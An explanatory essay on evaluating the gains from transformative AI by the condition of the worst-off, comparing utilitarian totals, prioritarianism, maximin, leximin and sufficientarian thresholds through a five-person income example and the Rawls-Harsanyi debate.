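# Judging transformative AI by the condition of the worst-off

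## What does it mean to judge AI by the condition of the worst-off?

Judging artificial intelligence (AI) by the condition of the worst-off means looking only at the people who have the least once AI has had its effects, and counting the outcome as better the higher their level is. The worst-off are those with the lowest level of whatever is being measured, such as income, consumption or well-being. Discussions of advanced AI usually focus instead on how much richer it could make the world in total. The two tests don't always agree, because the total can grow enormously while the lowest level stays the same.

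The choice between them matters mainly because AI's gains may not spread. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), without redistribution they would probably go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres. Many people also start from very little. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day and that two billion people have no internet access.

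### The basic terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy uses the term this way, but found that most readers took it to mean something much smaller. To show the scale it meant, it charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war. Economists often define the term by what the machines can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* requires that they perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that they asked their contributors to assume something like a "country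 of geniuses in a data center". None of these definitions specifies who gains, so AI could meet all of them while the poorest tenth of humanity stayed on the same income.

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, spreads across most sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. A technology can meet this weaker standard without being transformative. The later industrial revolutions brought electricity and then computers into general use, but by Open Philanthropy's measures they were smaller changes than the original one.

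How widely an invention's benefits spread depends partly on what the people who control it decide. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two cases. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the design without paying. Both inventions are single devices and much easier to copy than an advanced AI system, so they are only a limited guide to how AI's benefits might spread.

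The aggregate gain is the sum of gains over all people, whoever receives them. A floor is a minimum level below which nobody is to fall. A floor is not the same thing as the lowest level that somebody actually has: the lowest level is a fact about an outcome, while a floor is a commitment about it, which people may keep or break. A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's levels of well-being into one score for ranking outcomes. Write the levels of *n* people as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The test of total gains then uses the score

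W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

and the test of the worst-off uses

W = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Many other formulas exist, including some that count everybody but give extra weight to gains at the bottom.

The levels in the definition are levels of well-being, or how well people's lives go, which income measures only roughly. An extra dollar a day matters far more to someone who has two dollars than to someone who has two thousand. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that for most people the value of further wealth falls off fairly quickly. Income also misses some improvements in people's lives. One chapter in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce argues that gross domestic product, the standard measure of output, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personal services. A farmer who gets good medical advice from a free chatbot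 is better off with no change in income. Conversely, *AI and the Economy* (2026) warns that higher productivity and faster innovation do not automatically improve welfare for all.

A common complaint about adding up benefits across people is that it treats a rich person's dollar and a poor person's dollar alike. This applies only to adding up dollars. Someone who adds up well-being has already accounted for a dollar doing more for a poor person, and may still disagree with someone who judges only by the condition of the worst-off.

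### Five people and three outcomes

Suppose five people have daily incomes of 2, 5, 10, 40 and 100 dollars today, and AI could lead to outcome A, B or C. All figures are incomes after taxes, gifts and transfers, in dollars of constant purchasing power.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 157 | 2 |
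| Outcome A | 2 | 6 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,228 | 2 |
| Outcome B | 4 | 12 | 30 | 100 | 400 | 546 | 4 |
| Outcome C | 6 | 7 | 12 | 45 | 110 | 180 | 6 |

A ranks first and C last by total income, but ranking by the lowest income reverses the order. A raises total income by 2,071 dollars a day, of which 1,900 dollars, or about 92 per cent, goes to the person who was already richest, and the poorest person gets nothing. C raises total income by only 23 dollars a day, but it triples the poorest person's income.

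Nobody in the example ends up with less than today, which is a favourable assumption. In another chapter that Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton describe a "double harm" to workers in countries that import AI, who lose jobs and also lose purchasing power because AI providers with monopoly power take the surplus. The example excludes such losses, so the tests differ only in how they count gains.

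Each test has an awkward consequence. Ranking by the total puts A above B, although the three poorest people all have less in A. If we rank by the minimum, C comes above B, although four of the five people have less in C. The second-poorest person gets 7 dollars a day in C, compared with 12 in B. That person is poor too, and it is not obvious why two more dollars for the poorest should outweigh five fewer for the second-poorest.

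A defender of the total could reply that we can choose A and then move some money to the poorest person. Taking 4 dollars a day from the richest person, 0.2 per cent of that income, would raise the lowest income to 6 dollars, the same as in C. If the transfer cost nothing, the total would still be 2,228. But this would be a fourth outcome, because the figures for A already include every transfer that people in fact make. Whether it is available depends on whether somebody will pay. Much of the practical disagreement about AI and poverty is therefore more about how likely people are to share than about whether growth is good.

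The minimum also doesn't depend on which person is poorest. If the richest and the poorest person in A exchanged incomes, the lowest income would still be 2 dollars. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of reshuffling "permutation". They say that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons typically want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few poor people swapped places with the rich.

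### Where the demand came from

Calls for AI to benefit the worst-off in particular mostly came after calls for it to benefit everyone. An early and influential example of the broader call is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar in California. 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed it. The shared-benefit principle is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible," and a related principle is that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity.

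Taken literally, the shared-benefit principle counts how many people gain, which matches neither of the two tests. Four people gain in outcome A and five in B and C, so the principle favours B and C over A but gives no reason to choose between B and C. It also doesn't specify how much people must gain, so an outcome in which everybody gained one cent a day would do as well as B.

*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to the principle. The psychologist Joshua Greene thought it mattered because of its timing. Some person, company or nation will have the technology first, and the principle establishes in advance that "It's not yours." John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the principle to state explicitly that people should benefit regardless of what they can afford. The philosopher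 Patrick Lin objected to the underlying reasoning, arguing that a rule about benefiting as many people as possible can permit severe harm to a small group for the sake of the larger community. The wording doesn't rule this out, and the people who are hardest to reach, whom a rule based on numbers can most easily leave out, will presumably often be the poorest.

Companies adopted similar language. Members of the Partnership on AI, an association founded by industry, subscribe to its *Tenets*, which contain the same phrase about benefiting and empowering as many people as possible. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and defines the term as AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states the company's purpose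 as developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI (2026) came somewhat closer to a statement about individuals when it listed "universal prosperity" among its principles and wrote that it wants a future in which everyone can have an excellent life.

These pledges name no minimum, so it is hard to see what would count as breaking them. "Humanity" benefits in outcome A if the word means the five people taken together. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also reserves the right to change its positions as it learns more, though it expects universal prosperity to remain important. Fortune (2026) reported a related argument by the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety because its mission no longer mentions safety explicitly. It also seems hard to hold a company's board accountable for a level of income that no mission statement mentions.

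Gabriel, in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political philosopher John Rawls to argue that fair outcomes require particular attention to how AI affects the worst-off members of society. Miliband (2026), in *Who Will Benefit From the AI Revolution?*, argues that the technology now making fortunes in Silicon Valley can also help "the least fortunate", but this claim doesn't set a standard that AI must meet.

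Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a position in between. They argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not merely to have an opportunity to benefit. In response to the objection that inventors acquire a special right to the rewards of their work, they accept that some people may be owed more than others but reject a right to exclusive benefit. On this view, outcome A wrongs the poorest person, who gets nothing. We cannot choose between B and C on this claim alone, because everyone gains in both.

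### A future, a scheme or a machine's aims

One can judge a whole future, a scheme for sharing gains, or the aims of an AI system by the condition of the worst-off, and the verdicts may differ.

Bostrom and colleagues apply something close to this standard to whole futures. They want everybody alive at the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) to get some share of the benefit, because everybody will bear some of the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so they think fairness requires that she also gain if things go well. They also want a guaranteed floor well above zero, because in a world of such abundance a small fraction of output would buy everyone a good life. They care mainly that this fraction is not zero. As an illustration, they suggest that 5 per cent of world output could give every person an income of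 $40,000 a year, which would take an economy 50 to 75 times the size of that of 2017. A reader who expects much less growth can still accept the argument from risk, but the floor would then take a larger share of output, which makes the argument from abundance much weaker. Neither argument requires raising the lowest level as high as possible.

Judging a scheme for sharing gains means comparing the world with the scheme to the world without it. Suppose outcome A is coming and a fund would pay the poorest person one dollar a day, perhaps using money from a windfall clause (an AI firm's binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits). The fund raises the lowest income from 2 dollars to 3, so it is a good scheme by this test, though the result is still worse than B, where the lowest income is 4. The test also measures the lowest income rather than inequality. *Redistributive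 Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares policies with a baseline of no intervention, in scenarios ranging from AI as a mere tool to full automation, and tracks their effect on overall inequality. That is useful to know, but if the richest person in A simply lost 1,000 dollars a day, inequality would fall and the poorest would still live on 2.

The aims of an AI system become a question of distributive justice once the system has enough power to affect who gets what. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out social welfare functions that a transformative AI might maximise. With a "Benthamite" function, named after Jeremy Bentham, it would pursue total well-being. With a "Rawlsian" one, it would care only about the least well-off individual and would have an incentive to move consumption from rich to poor until everyone was equally well off. The paper concedes that nobody knows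 which function is right. Gabriel moves partway towards the Rawlsian function by suggesting that an AI system might have to benefit the world's worst-off people before it counts as aligned with human values. Giving an AI system such an aim goes much further than using the lowest income to grade results. A government that grades results this way can still decide how to raise the lowest income, and voters can remove it, whereas the Rawlsian system in the model would redistribute consumption itself.

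## How do priority to the worse-off and maximin rank outcomes?

Adding up everyone's gains and looking only at the poorest person are opposite ends of a range of tests, and neither ranks outcome B first in the five-person example. Prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can rank B first. Maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, puts C first whatever happens to the other four people.

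### The formulas

Let uᵢ be the well-being of person i in a group of n people. Utilitarians, who hold that only the total of well-being matters, score an outcome by the plain sum u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. Prioritarians apply a function g to each level before they add:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ).

Here g must be increasing, so that extra well-being always raises the score W, and strictly concave, so that its curve flattens as u rises. If g is the square root, for example, raising a person from 1 to 2 units of well-being adds 0.41 to W, while raising a person from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Maximin scores an outcome by the well-being of the worst-off person, min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), and ignores everyone else.

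Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, adds a way to break ties in maximin. We order the people in each outcome from worst-off to best-off and compare the lowest levels of well-being. If these are equal, we compare the second-lowest levels, and so on until we find a difference. The outcome with the higher level at that point is better. If well-being can take any value, no formula can give every outcome a single score that always agrees with this ranking.

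The tie-break changes how A compares with today. The poorest person has 2 dollars a day in both, so maximin ranks A no higher than today, although four people have gained and nobody has lost. Leximin ranks A higher because the second-poorest person has 6 dollars instead of 5.

### Money and well-being

Utilitarians can favour the poor because an extra unit of money adds less well-being the more money a person has. This is a claim about how u depends on income. Prioritarians add a claim about g, that a unit of well-being counts for more when the person receiving it is at a lower level. Parfit (1995) compares the two ideas in *Equality or Priority?*, saying that resources have diminishing marginal utility and that, for prioritarians, utility has diminishing moral importance. The claim about money is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. If a rich person would gain more well-being from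 a resource than a poor person would, utilitarians would give it to the rich person. The claim about g is a moral one, so no fact about what people do with money could refute it.

Parfit uses a case from Thomas Nagel to isolate the moral claim. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the handicapped child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulates that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other child would from the city, so a utilitarian parent would choose the suburb. If we still think it more urgent to help the handicapped child, we can't be relying on diminishing returns, because the gains he compares already reflect them.

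### The ranking of A, B and C

Suppose that person i's well-being is uᵢ = ln xᵢ, the natural logarithm of their daily income xᵢ in dollars. Doubling a person's income then adds about 0.69 units to their well-being, whether they are rich or poor. Suppose also that g is the square root.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 2,228 | 546 | 180 | A |
| Utilitarian sum of ln x | 18.38 | 17.87 | 14.73 | A |
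| Prioritarian sum of √(ln x) | 8.96 | 9.19 | 8.43 | B |
| Maximin, lowest ln x | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.79 | C |

Leximin agrees with maximin here, since no two of these outcomes have the same lowest level.

The logarithm removes most of A's advantage but not all of it. Moving from A to B doubles the incomes of the two poorest people and raises the third person's by half, which adds 1.79 units of well-being. It also halves the fourth person's income and cuts the richest person's to a fifth of its level in A, which removes 2.30 units. The richest person's loss accounts for 1.61 of those units, which is enough to keep A ahead.

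Taking the square root turns the poorest person's gain of 0.69 units into 0.34 points of score and the richest person's loss of 1.61 units into 0.31 points. Doubling an income of 2 dollars therefore counts for slightly more than the difference between 400 dollars and 2,000, so B now ranks above A.

C ranks first only if the priority to the worse-off is much stronger. Compared with B, C raises the poorest person's well-being by 0.41 units and lowers that of the other four by a total of 3.54 units. The square root gives the poorest person's gain far too little extra weight to outweigh those losses. A function such as g(u) = −1/u³, which is extremely steep at low levels, puts C first. As functions of this kind get steeper, the ranking approaches leximin.

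A utilitarian could also rank B first. If well-being were −1/x instead of ln x, so that it levelled off faster as income rose, the utilitarian sums would be −0.72 for A, −0.38 for B and −0.42 for C. So two people may agree that B is better than A, one because of a moral view about the worse off and the other only because of a factual view about how little extra income adds to the well-being of the rich.

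### Priority and equality

Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is in absolute terms, not about whether others are better off. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Telic egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, think by contrast that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others.

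The difference shows up when outcomes become more equal only because some people lose and nobody gains. Suppose a disaster in outcome A destroys all income above 2 dollars a day, leaving all five people with 2 dollars. A telic egalitarian must regard this as in one way better, although it harms four people and helps nobody. Parfit calls this the levelling-down objection, and gives a harsher version in which we blind the sighted without helping the blind. Some egalitarians accept the consequence, including Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anybody, since equality is not all that matters.

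A moderate egalitarian may reply that the losses always outweigh the gain in equality, so levelling down never makes things better on the whole. Parfit (2012) finds this reply insufficient, because we should also reject a theory that is implausible about which facts make outcomes better or worse. But he does not consider the levelling-down objection decisive. Many people believe it is bad if a murderer escapes punishment, even when punishment would do no one any good. They already accept the only assumption the egalitarian needs here, that something can be bad without being bad for anybody.

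Prioritarians avoid the objection altogether. The disaster lowers four people's well-being and raises no one's, so the prioritarian score falls. Maximin does less well. The lowest income is 2 dollars both before and after the disaster, so maximin ranks the ruined outcome as exactly as good as A, and we need leximin to rank it as worse.

Priority can also support judgements that look egalitarian. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other. Either one half is at level 100 and the other at 200, or both are at 140. Utilitarians favour the unequal world because its average is higher. A prioritarian may favour the equal one, judging that a gain of 40 for the worse off matters more than a loss of 60 for the better off. But that requires each unit of the gain to count for more than one and a half times as much as each unit of the loss. Taking the square root of each level doesn't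 give the gain enough extra weight, so the unequal world still ranks higher, by 24.1 to 23.7 for each pair of people. Parfit admits that the priority view doesn't specify how much extra weight to give, and that we must use our judgement.

### When only one person is involved

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that prioritarians go wrong about choices that affect a single person. To put their argument in simple numbers, suppose someone will soon develop either a severe illness that leaves them at well-being level 1 or a mild one that leaves them at level 9, with an even chance of each. Before they know which, they must choose between a drug that would raise them from 1 to 4 if the illness is severe and one that would raise them from 9 to 12 if it is mild. Either drug offers an even chance of gaining 3 units, so a person who wants the highest expected well-being has no reason to prefer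 one.

With the square root as g, however, treating the severe illness adds 1.00 to the score and treating the mild one adds only 0.46. A prioritarian stranger choosing for this person would therefore insist on the drug for the severe illness. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger has no good reason to insist, because nobody else is competing for the benefit. If two different people were going to have one illness each, their claims would compete, and the person with the severe illness would have the stronger claim. Prioritarians give the same extra weight in both cases, so they seem to miss the importance of whether one person or two are involved.

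One answer is to accept the result and say that it is especially bad for a life to go very badly, even if the person would have been willing to take the chance. Another is to apply g to each person's expected well-being. Either drug raises the expectation from 5 to 6.5, so the stranger can be indifferent too. But suppose that two people each have an even chance of being the one with the severe illness. Their expectations are again 6.5 whichever drug we buy, so this version gives us no reason to help the one who will turn out worse off. That seems a serious objection to a view meant to give priority to the worse off. The problem doesn't affect the ranking of A, B and C, where we know the incomes for certain, but it arises when AI's effects are uncertain.

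### Rawls's difference principle

The best-known principle of the maximin kind is Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999). It permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. It applies to a society's main institutions, and only alongside equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. For instance, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers if those prospects encourage them to do things that raise the workers' prospects too.

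Rawls calls a scheme perfectly just if no change in the prospects of the better off could improve those of the worst off. A scheme is just throughout, though not the best, if the advantages of the better off help the worst off and larger advantages would help them more. A scheme is unjust if smaller advantages for the better off would leave the worst off with more. Outcome A is unjust in this sense if institutions could move some of the richest person's 2,000 dollars to the poorest person without causing other losses to the worst off.

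Rawls argues for the principle from what he calls the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or chances. He thinks it reasonable for them to judge each set of rules by its worst possible outcome, for three reasons. They have no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about what they might gain above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives might leave them in conditions they could hardly accept. These reasons are strongest together, and they don't all hold in the choice between B and C. The second fails because a person who is sure of 6 dollars a day, the minimum in C, has good reason to care about the chance of 12 or 30.

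In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls stressed that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". An objection to the rule is therefore not automatically an objection to the standard.

### Harsanyi's attack

The economist Harsanyi (1975) objected to both in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He illustrated his objection to the rule for choice with a New Yorker who has two job offers, a tedious one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst result of accepting the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to stay at home, however unlikely a crash may be.

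Harsanyi objected to the difference principle as a standard of distribution by describing a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. The difference principle implies that the cancer patient, who is worse off, should get it, but Harsanyi thought it was common sense to treat the otherwise healthy patient. The case is much less of a problem for prioritarians, who can give the cancer patient's extra months more weight and still find that the other patient's return to normal health outweighs them.

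Harsanyi's own proposal also has us choose between societies without knowing our place in them, but it adds probabilities. We assume an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of a society's n members, and we maximise expected utility. We would therefore choose the society with the highest average utility. In the five-person example, with logarithmic utility, an equal chance of each place in A is worth as much as a guaranteed income of about 39 dollars a day. The figure is about 36 dollars for B and 19 for C, so Harsanyi's chooser would take A and accept a one-in-five chance of living on 2 dollars a day.

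Rawls objected to probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses. Whichever bet you pick, you act as if its chance of paying were at least one half. By the same reasoning, people who follow maximin behind the veil act as if they were almost certain to end up in the worst place, and Harsanyi saw no justification for that.

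This is a good argument about how an individual should bet, but it doesn't settle what counts as a fair distribution. Harsanyi himself notes that we can read the equal chances as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight in advance. Combined with expected utility, the equal chances make a unit of well-being count the same however well off its recipient is, which prioritarians deny. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, likewise argues that the two men disagreed about moral ideals rather than a technical point of decision theory. On this reading, Rawls was modelling autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi was modelling an ideal of impersonality.

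Rawls replied to the medical example that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle", meant for institutions and not for a doctor's choice between patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". The same difficulty arises when we ask whether a whole health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi also asked at what number of people the basic principles of morality are supposed to change. He seems right on this point.

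Harsanyi also objected that if technology will make later generations richer anyway, saving for them takes from the poorer and gives to the richer, so the difference principle would require no net saving. Rawls avoids this only by assuming that people in the original position care about their descendants. Utilitarianism has the opposite problem of requiring too much saving. Harsanyi reports that Frank Ramsey's 1928 calculation could easily require a society to save more than half of its income, though he thought more realistic assumptions would lower the figure.

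Harsanyi did see a use for maximin in practical work such as designing income taxes. It requires fewer detailed comparisons of different people's well-being, and he accepted its results there as approximations.

### A penny at the bottom

Rawls himself raised what is probably the most serious difficulty for maximin. It seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars should depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He compared this to a choice between an option that yields either 0 or n and one that yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second option because its worst outcome, 1/n, is always more than 0. It does so even when n is a million, so that the first option offers a chance of a million and the second offers at most 1.

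He replies that such cases don't arise in a just society. The higher rewards of the better off presumably cover the costs of training or meet the needs of organisations, so they contribute to the general advantage. Open competition and a growing supply of educated people then tend to reduce large differences. For simplicity, he also assumes that people's prospects are "close-knit", meaning that no one's prospects can rise or fall without changing everyone else's.

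This reply is weaker for transformative AI than for an economy that runs on human skill. More education can lower the premium on educated work, but it is hard to see how it would lower the returns to owning machines that do the work instead. Outcome A also clearly fails close-knitness, since the richest person gains 1,900 dollars a day and the poorest person's income doesn't change. Rawls expected that where the better off stand to gain a great deal, there will surely be some way to help the less advantaged too. Such a way may well exist, but it helps them only if someone uses it.

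Taken literally, maximin implies that a tiny gain at the bottom outweighs any loss above it. If B were replaced by an outcome in which all five people have 4.01 dollars a day, total daily income would fall from 546 dollars to about 20, and four people would lose most of what they had, one of them 99 per cent of it. Maximin would rank this as an improvement because the lowest income would rise by one cent.

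Leximin doesn't solve this problem. It differs from maximin only when the lowest levels are equal, and it then lets a small gain for the next worst-off person outweigh a much larger loss for someone better off. In *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation*, Gibson compares the levels (6, 6, 2) and (55, 5, 2). Leximin ranks (6, 6, 2) higher, so one unit for the middle person outweighs 49 units for the person at the top.

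With a weaker priority the problem disappears. Under the square-root rule, the extra cent adds about 0.001 to the score, while the other four people's losses remove more than 3 points. But a rule that adds up everyone's weighted gains allows enough small gains to well-off people to outweigh a serious loss to a poor one. Suppose the poorest person's income falls from 4 dollars a day to 2, while people with 100 dollars a day each gain one dollar. The utilitarian sum of logarithms counts this as an improvement if at least 70 people gain, and the square-root rule does if at least 149 gain. Priority roughly doubles the number needed, but no positive weight on the small gains can rule out the trade. I find it hard to say that this is obviously better than maximin's mistake, though we can at least adjust how large this mistake is.

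### Choosing the weights

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar at Duke University, defends prioritarianism as a practical tool for assessing policies. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the amounts of money that people would pay for a policy's effects, and the rich can pay more. Adler would have analysts estimate each person's well-being and then apply a prioritarian formula. A convenient family of formulas, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, is

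W = (u₁^(1−γ) + u₂^(1−γ) + … + uₙ^(1−γ)) / (1−γ),

where γ (gamma) is the strength of the priority. At γ = 0 this is the utilitarian sum, at γ = 0.5 it ranks outcomes as the square root does, and as γ grows it approaches leximin. At γ = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, analysts add up the logarithms of well-being instead.

This helps with policy because people who disagree about γ can see whether their disagreement changes which outcome ranks first. In the five-person example, A ranks first if γ is below about 0.2, and C ranks first only if γ is above about 3.1. People who favor values between these can agree on B without settling on a value of γ.

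This agreement depends on where the scale of well-being starts. If well-being is the logarithm of daily income, a person living on one dollar a day has zero well-being. Measuring the same incomes in dollars per year raises every level by 5.90 units. The utilitarian ranking stays the same, because every total rises equally. But the square-root scores become 15.34 for A and 15.33 for B, so A comes first. An analyst therefore has to decide how bad a life must be to count as zero before using a prioritarian score.

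## What does it mean for everyone to have enough?

Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most is that everyone has enough. It sets a threshold for having enough and gives special importance to benefits for people below it. This threshold can prevent small gains for many comfortable people from outweighing a serious loss for a poor person, which can happen under prioritarianism.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). If everyone had enough money, Frankfurt argued, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". By his definition, people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more money than they have. To show how this differs from equality, Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to stay alive, with only forty units available.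 If they share equally, each gets four and all ten die, but eight can live if the other two get nothing.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, argues for a threshold by asking whether the worse off should still get priority when everyone is very well off. In the Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine either to 10 rich people, raising each from 80 to 82 units of well-being, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. Prioritarians must give more weight to each rich person's two units. Crisp sees no reason to do so, even if the groups were the same size. Crisp suggests that we give priority to the badly off out of compassion, which no longer applies once somebody has enough.

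Crisp's Compassion Principle therefore gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, provided that the benefits to them are not trivial, and gives no priority to anyone above it. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people it reaches, and the worse off those people are.

In one of Crisp's examples, we can either raise ten people from level 1 to level 51 or give a chocolate to each of 15,000 people at level 98. The Compassion Principle requires us to help the ten, however many people would get a chocolate. But if the threshold is 25, the principle also implies that raising one person from 22 to 24 takes priority over raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp thinks this is less implausible once we remember that compassion applies only below the threshold. Still, someone at 26 is barely better off than someone at 24, and it is hard to see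 why compassion should stop between them.

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separated two claims that sufficientarians had usually made together. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that above that threshold, further distributive requirements such as equality or priority don't apply.

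We can accept the positive thesis alone, as Liam Shields does. He holds that our reasons for benefiting people change at the threshold but need not disappear. As *Why not More Equality?* points out, his principle leaves open whether inequality above the threshold matters, so we can add an egalitarian or prioritarian rule there. Yitzhak Benbaji's weak sufficientarianism, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, still gives nobody priority above the threshold, but it removes the sudden drop at 25 by making priority shrink continuously to zero as people approach the threshold.

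### Three ways to score a shortfall

Often not everyone can have enough, and we then need a way to compare outcomes that all fall short. Let z be the threshold and xᵢ the daily income of person i. We could simply count the people whose income is below z. We could instead add up how far below it they are:

S = max(0, z − x₁) + max(0, z − x₂) + … + max(0, z − xₙ).

Anyone at or above the threshold adds nothing to S. We could instead give priority to the people furthest below it, for example by squaring each shortfall before adding. A lower score is better under all three rules.

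The table applies the first two rules to the five-person example. It shows how many people are below each threshold, followed by their total shortfall in dollars a day.

| Threshold | Today | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | 1 person, $1 | 1 person, $1 | nobody, $0 | nobody, $0 |
| $5 a day | 1 person, $3 | 1 person, $3 | 1 person, $1 | nobody, $0 |
| $10 a day | 2 people, $13 | 2 people, $12 | 1 person, $6 | 2 people, $7 |

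At a threshold of 3 dollars, B and C both leave nobody short, so the positive thesis gives no reason to choose between them. At 5 dollars, C is best. At 10 dollars, B is best on both measures, even though its poorest person has less than the poorest person in C. Sufficientarians disagree with maximin here because they care about the lowest income only as one shortfall among others. Squaring the shortfalls at 10 dollars gives 80 for A, 36 for B and 25 for C, which puts C first again.

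Counting the people below the threshold can favor helping someone who is better off over helping the poorest person. Suppose a fund has 4 dollars a day to spend in outcome A, and the threshold is 10 dollars. If the fund gives the money to the second-poorest person, that person rises from 6 dollars to 10 and the count falls from two to one. If it gives the money to the poorest person, that person rises from 2 dollars to 6 and the count stays at two. The total shortfall falls by 4 dollars either way. The squared score falls from 80 to 64 if the money goes to the second-poorest person and to 32 if it goes to the poorest, so only the third rule favors giving it to the poorest. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) quotes Shlomi Segall making the same complaint about a view that would lift better-off Smith over the threshold before helping worse-off Jones,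 who cannot reach it.

*Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) derives the counting rule from three axioms. Symmetry means it doesn't matter which person has which level. Separability means people who fare the same in two outcomes don't affect how we rank them. The axiom of sufficientarian judgment means that if everyone starts with the same amount and a change to one person's share makes society worse, no further change to anyone else's share can make it better. A prioritarian would reject this last axiom because it means no gain to one person, however large, can make up for another's loss.

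Counting the people who fall short does suit some goods. In Frankfurt's example, saving eight people leaves two short by five units each, while an equal split leaves all ten short by one unit each, and they all die. The total shortfall is 10 in both cases. Squaring each person's shortfall before adding gives 50 for saving eight and 10 for the equal split, so that rule favors the equal split. The right rule seems to depend on whether falling slightly short is nearly as bad as having nothing. That may be true of a dose of medicine, but each extra dollar of income usually helps, so adding up the shortfalls or their squares is more plausible for income.

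### Where the threshold comes from

Richard Arneson objects that a small change in someone's circumstances shouldn't make a large difference to what we ought to do, and that no particular level of income or well-being stands out as enough. One reply is that vague boundaries can still mark real differences, as the boundary between day and night does. Another is that some aims are satiable, meaning that we can meet them completely. Once people are free from deprivation, making them extremely free from it adds nothing.

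Timmer thinks these replies help, but also that the threshold need not be a natural fact. A natural threshold is something we discover, such as the number of calories a body requires. A political threshold is one that people could reasonably agree on as part of the best account of what they owe each other. Fair democratic procedures can then set its exact level, as long as people can challenge the result. Timmer adds that abrupt changes in priority are not unique to thresholds. Rawls puts basic liberties before opportunities, so a person has absolute priority until those liberties are secure, and then loses it.

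This is a good answer for a single country, where a legislature can set a minimum and revise it, but a weaker one for a worldwide floor. No electorate includes both the owners of AI companies and the poorest people in other countries, so no fair vote could settle the level between them.

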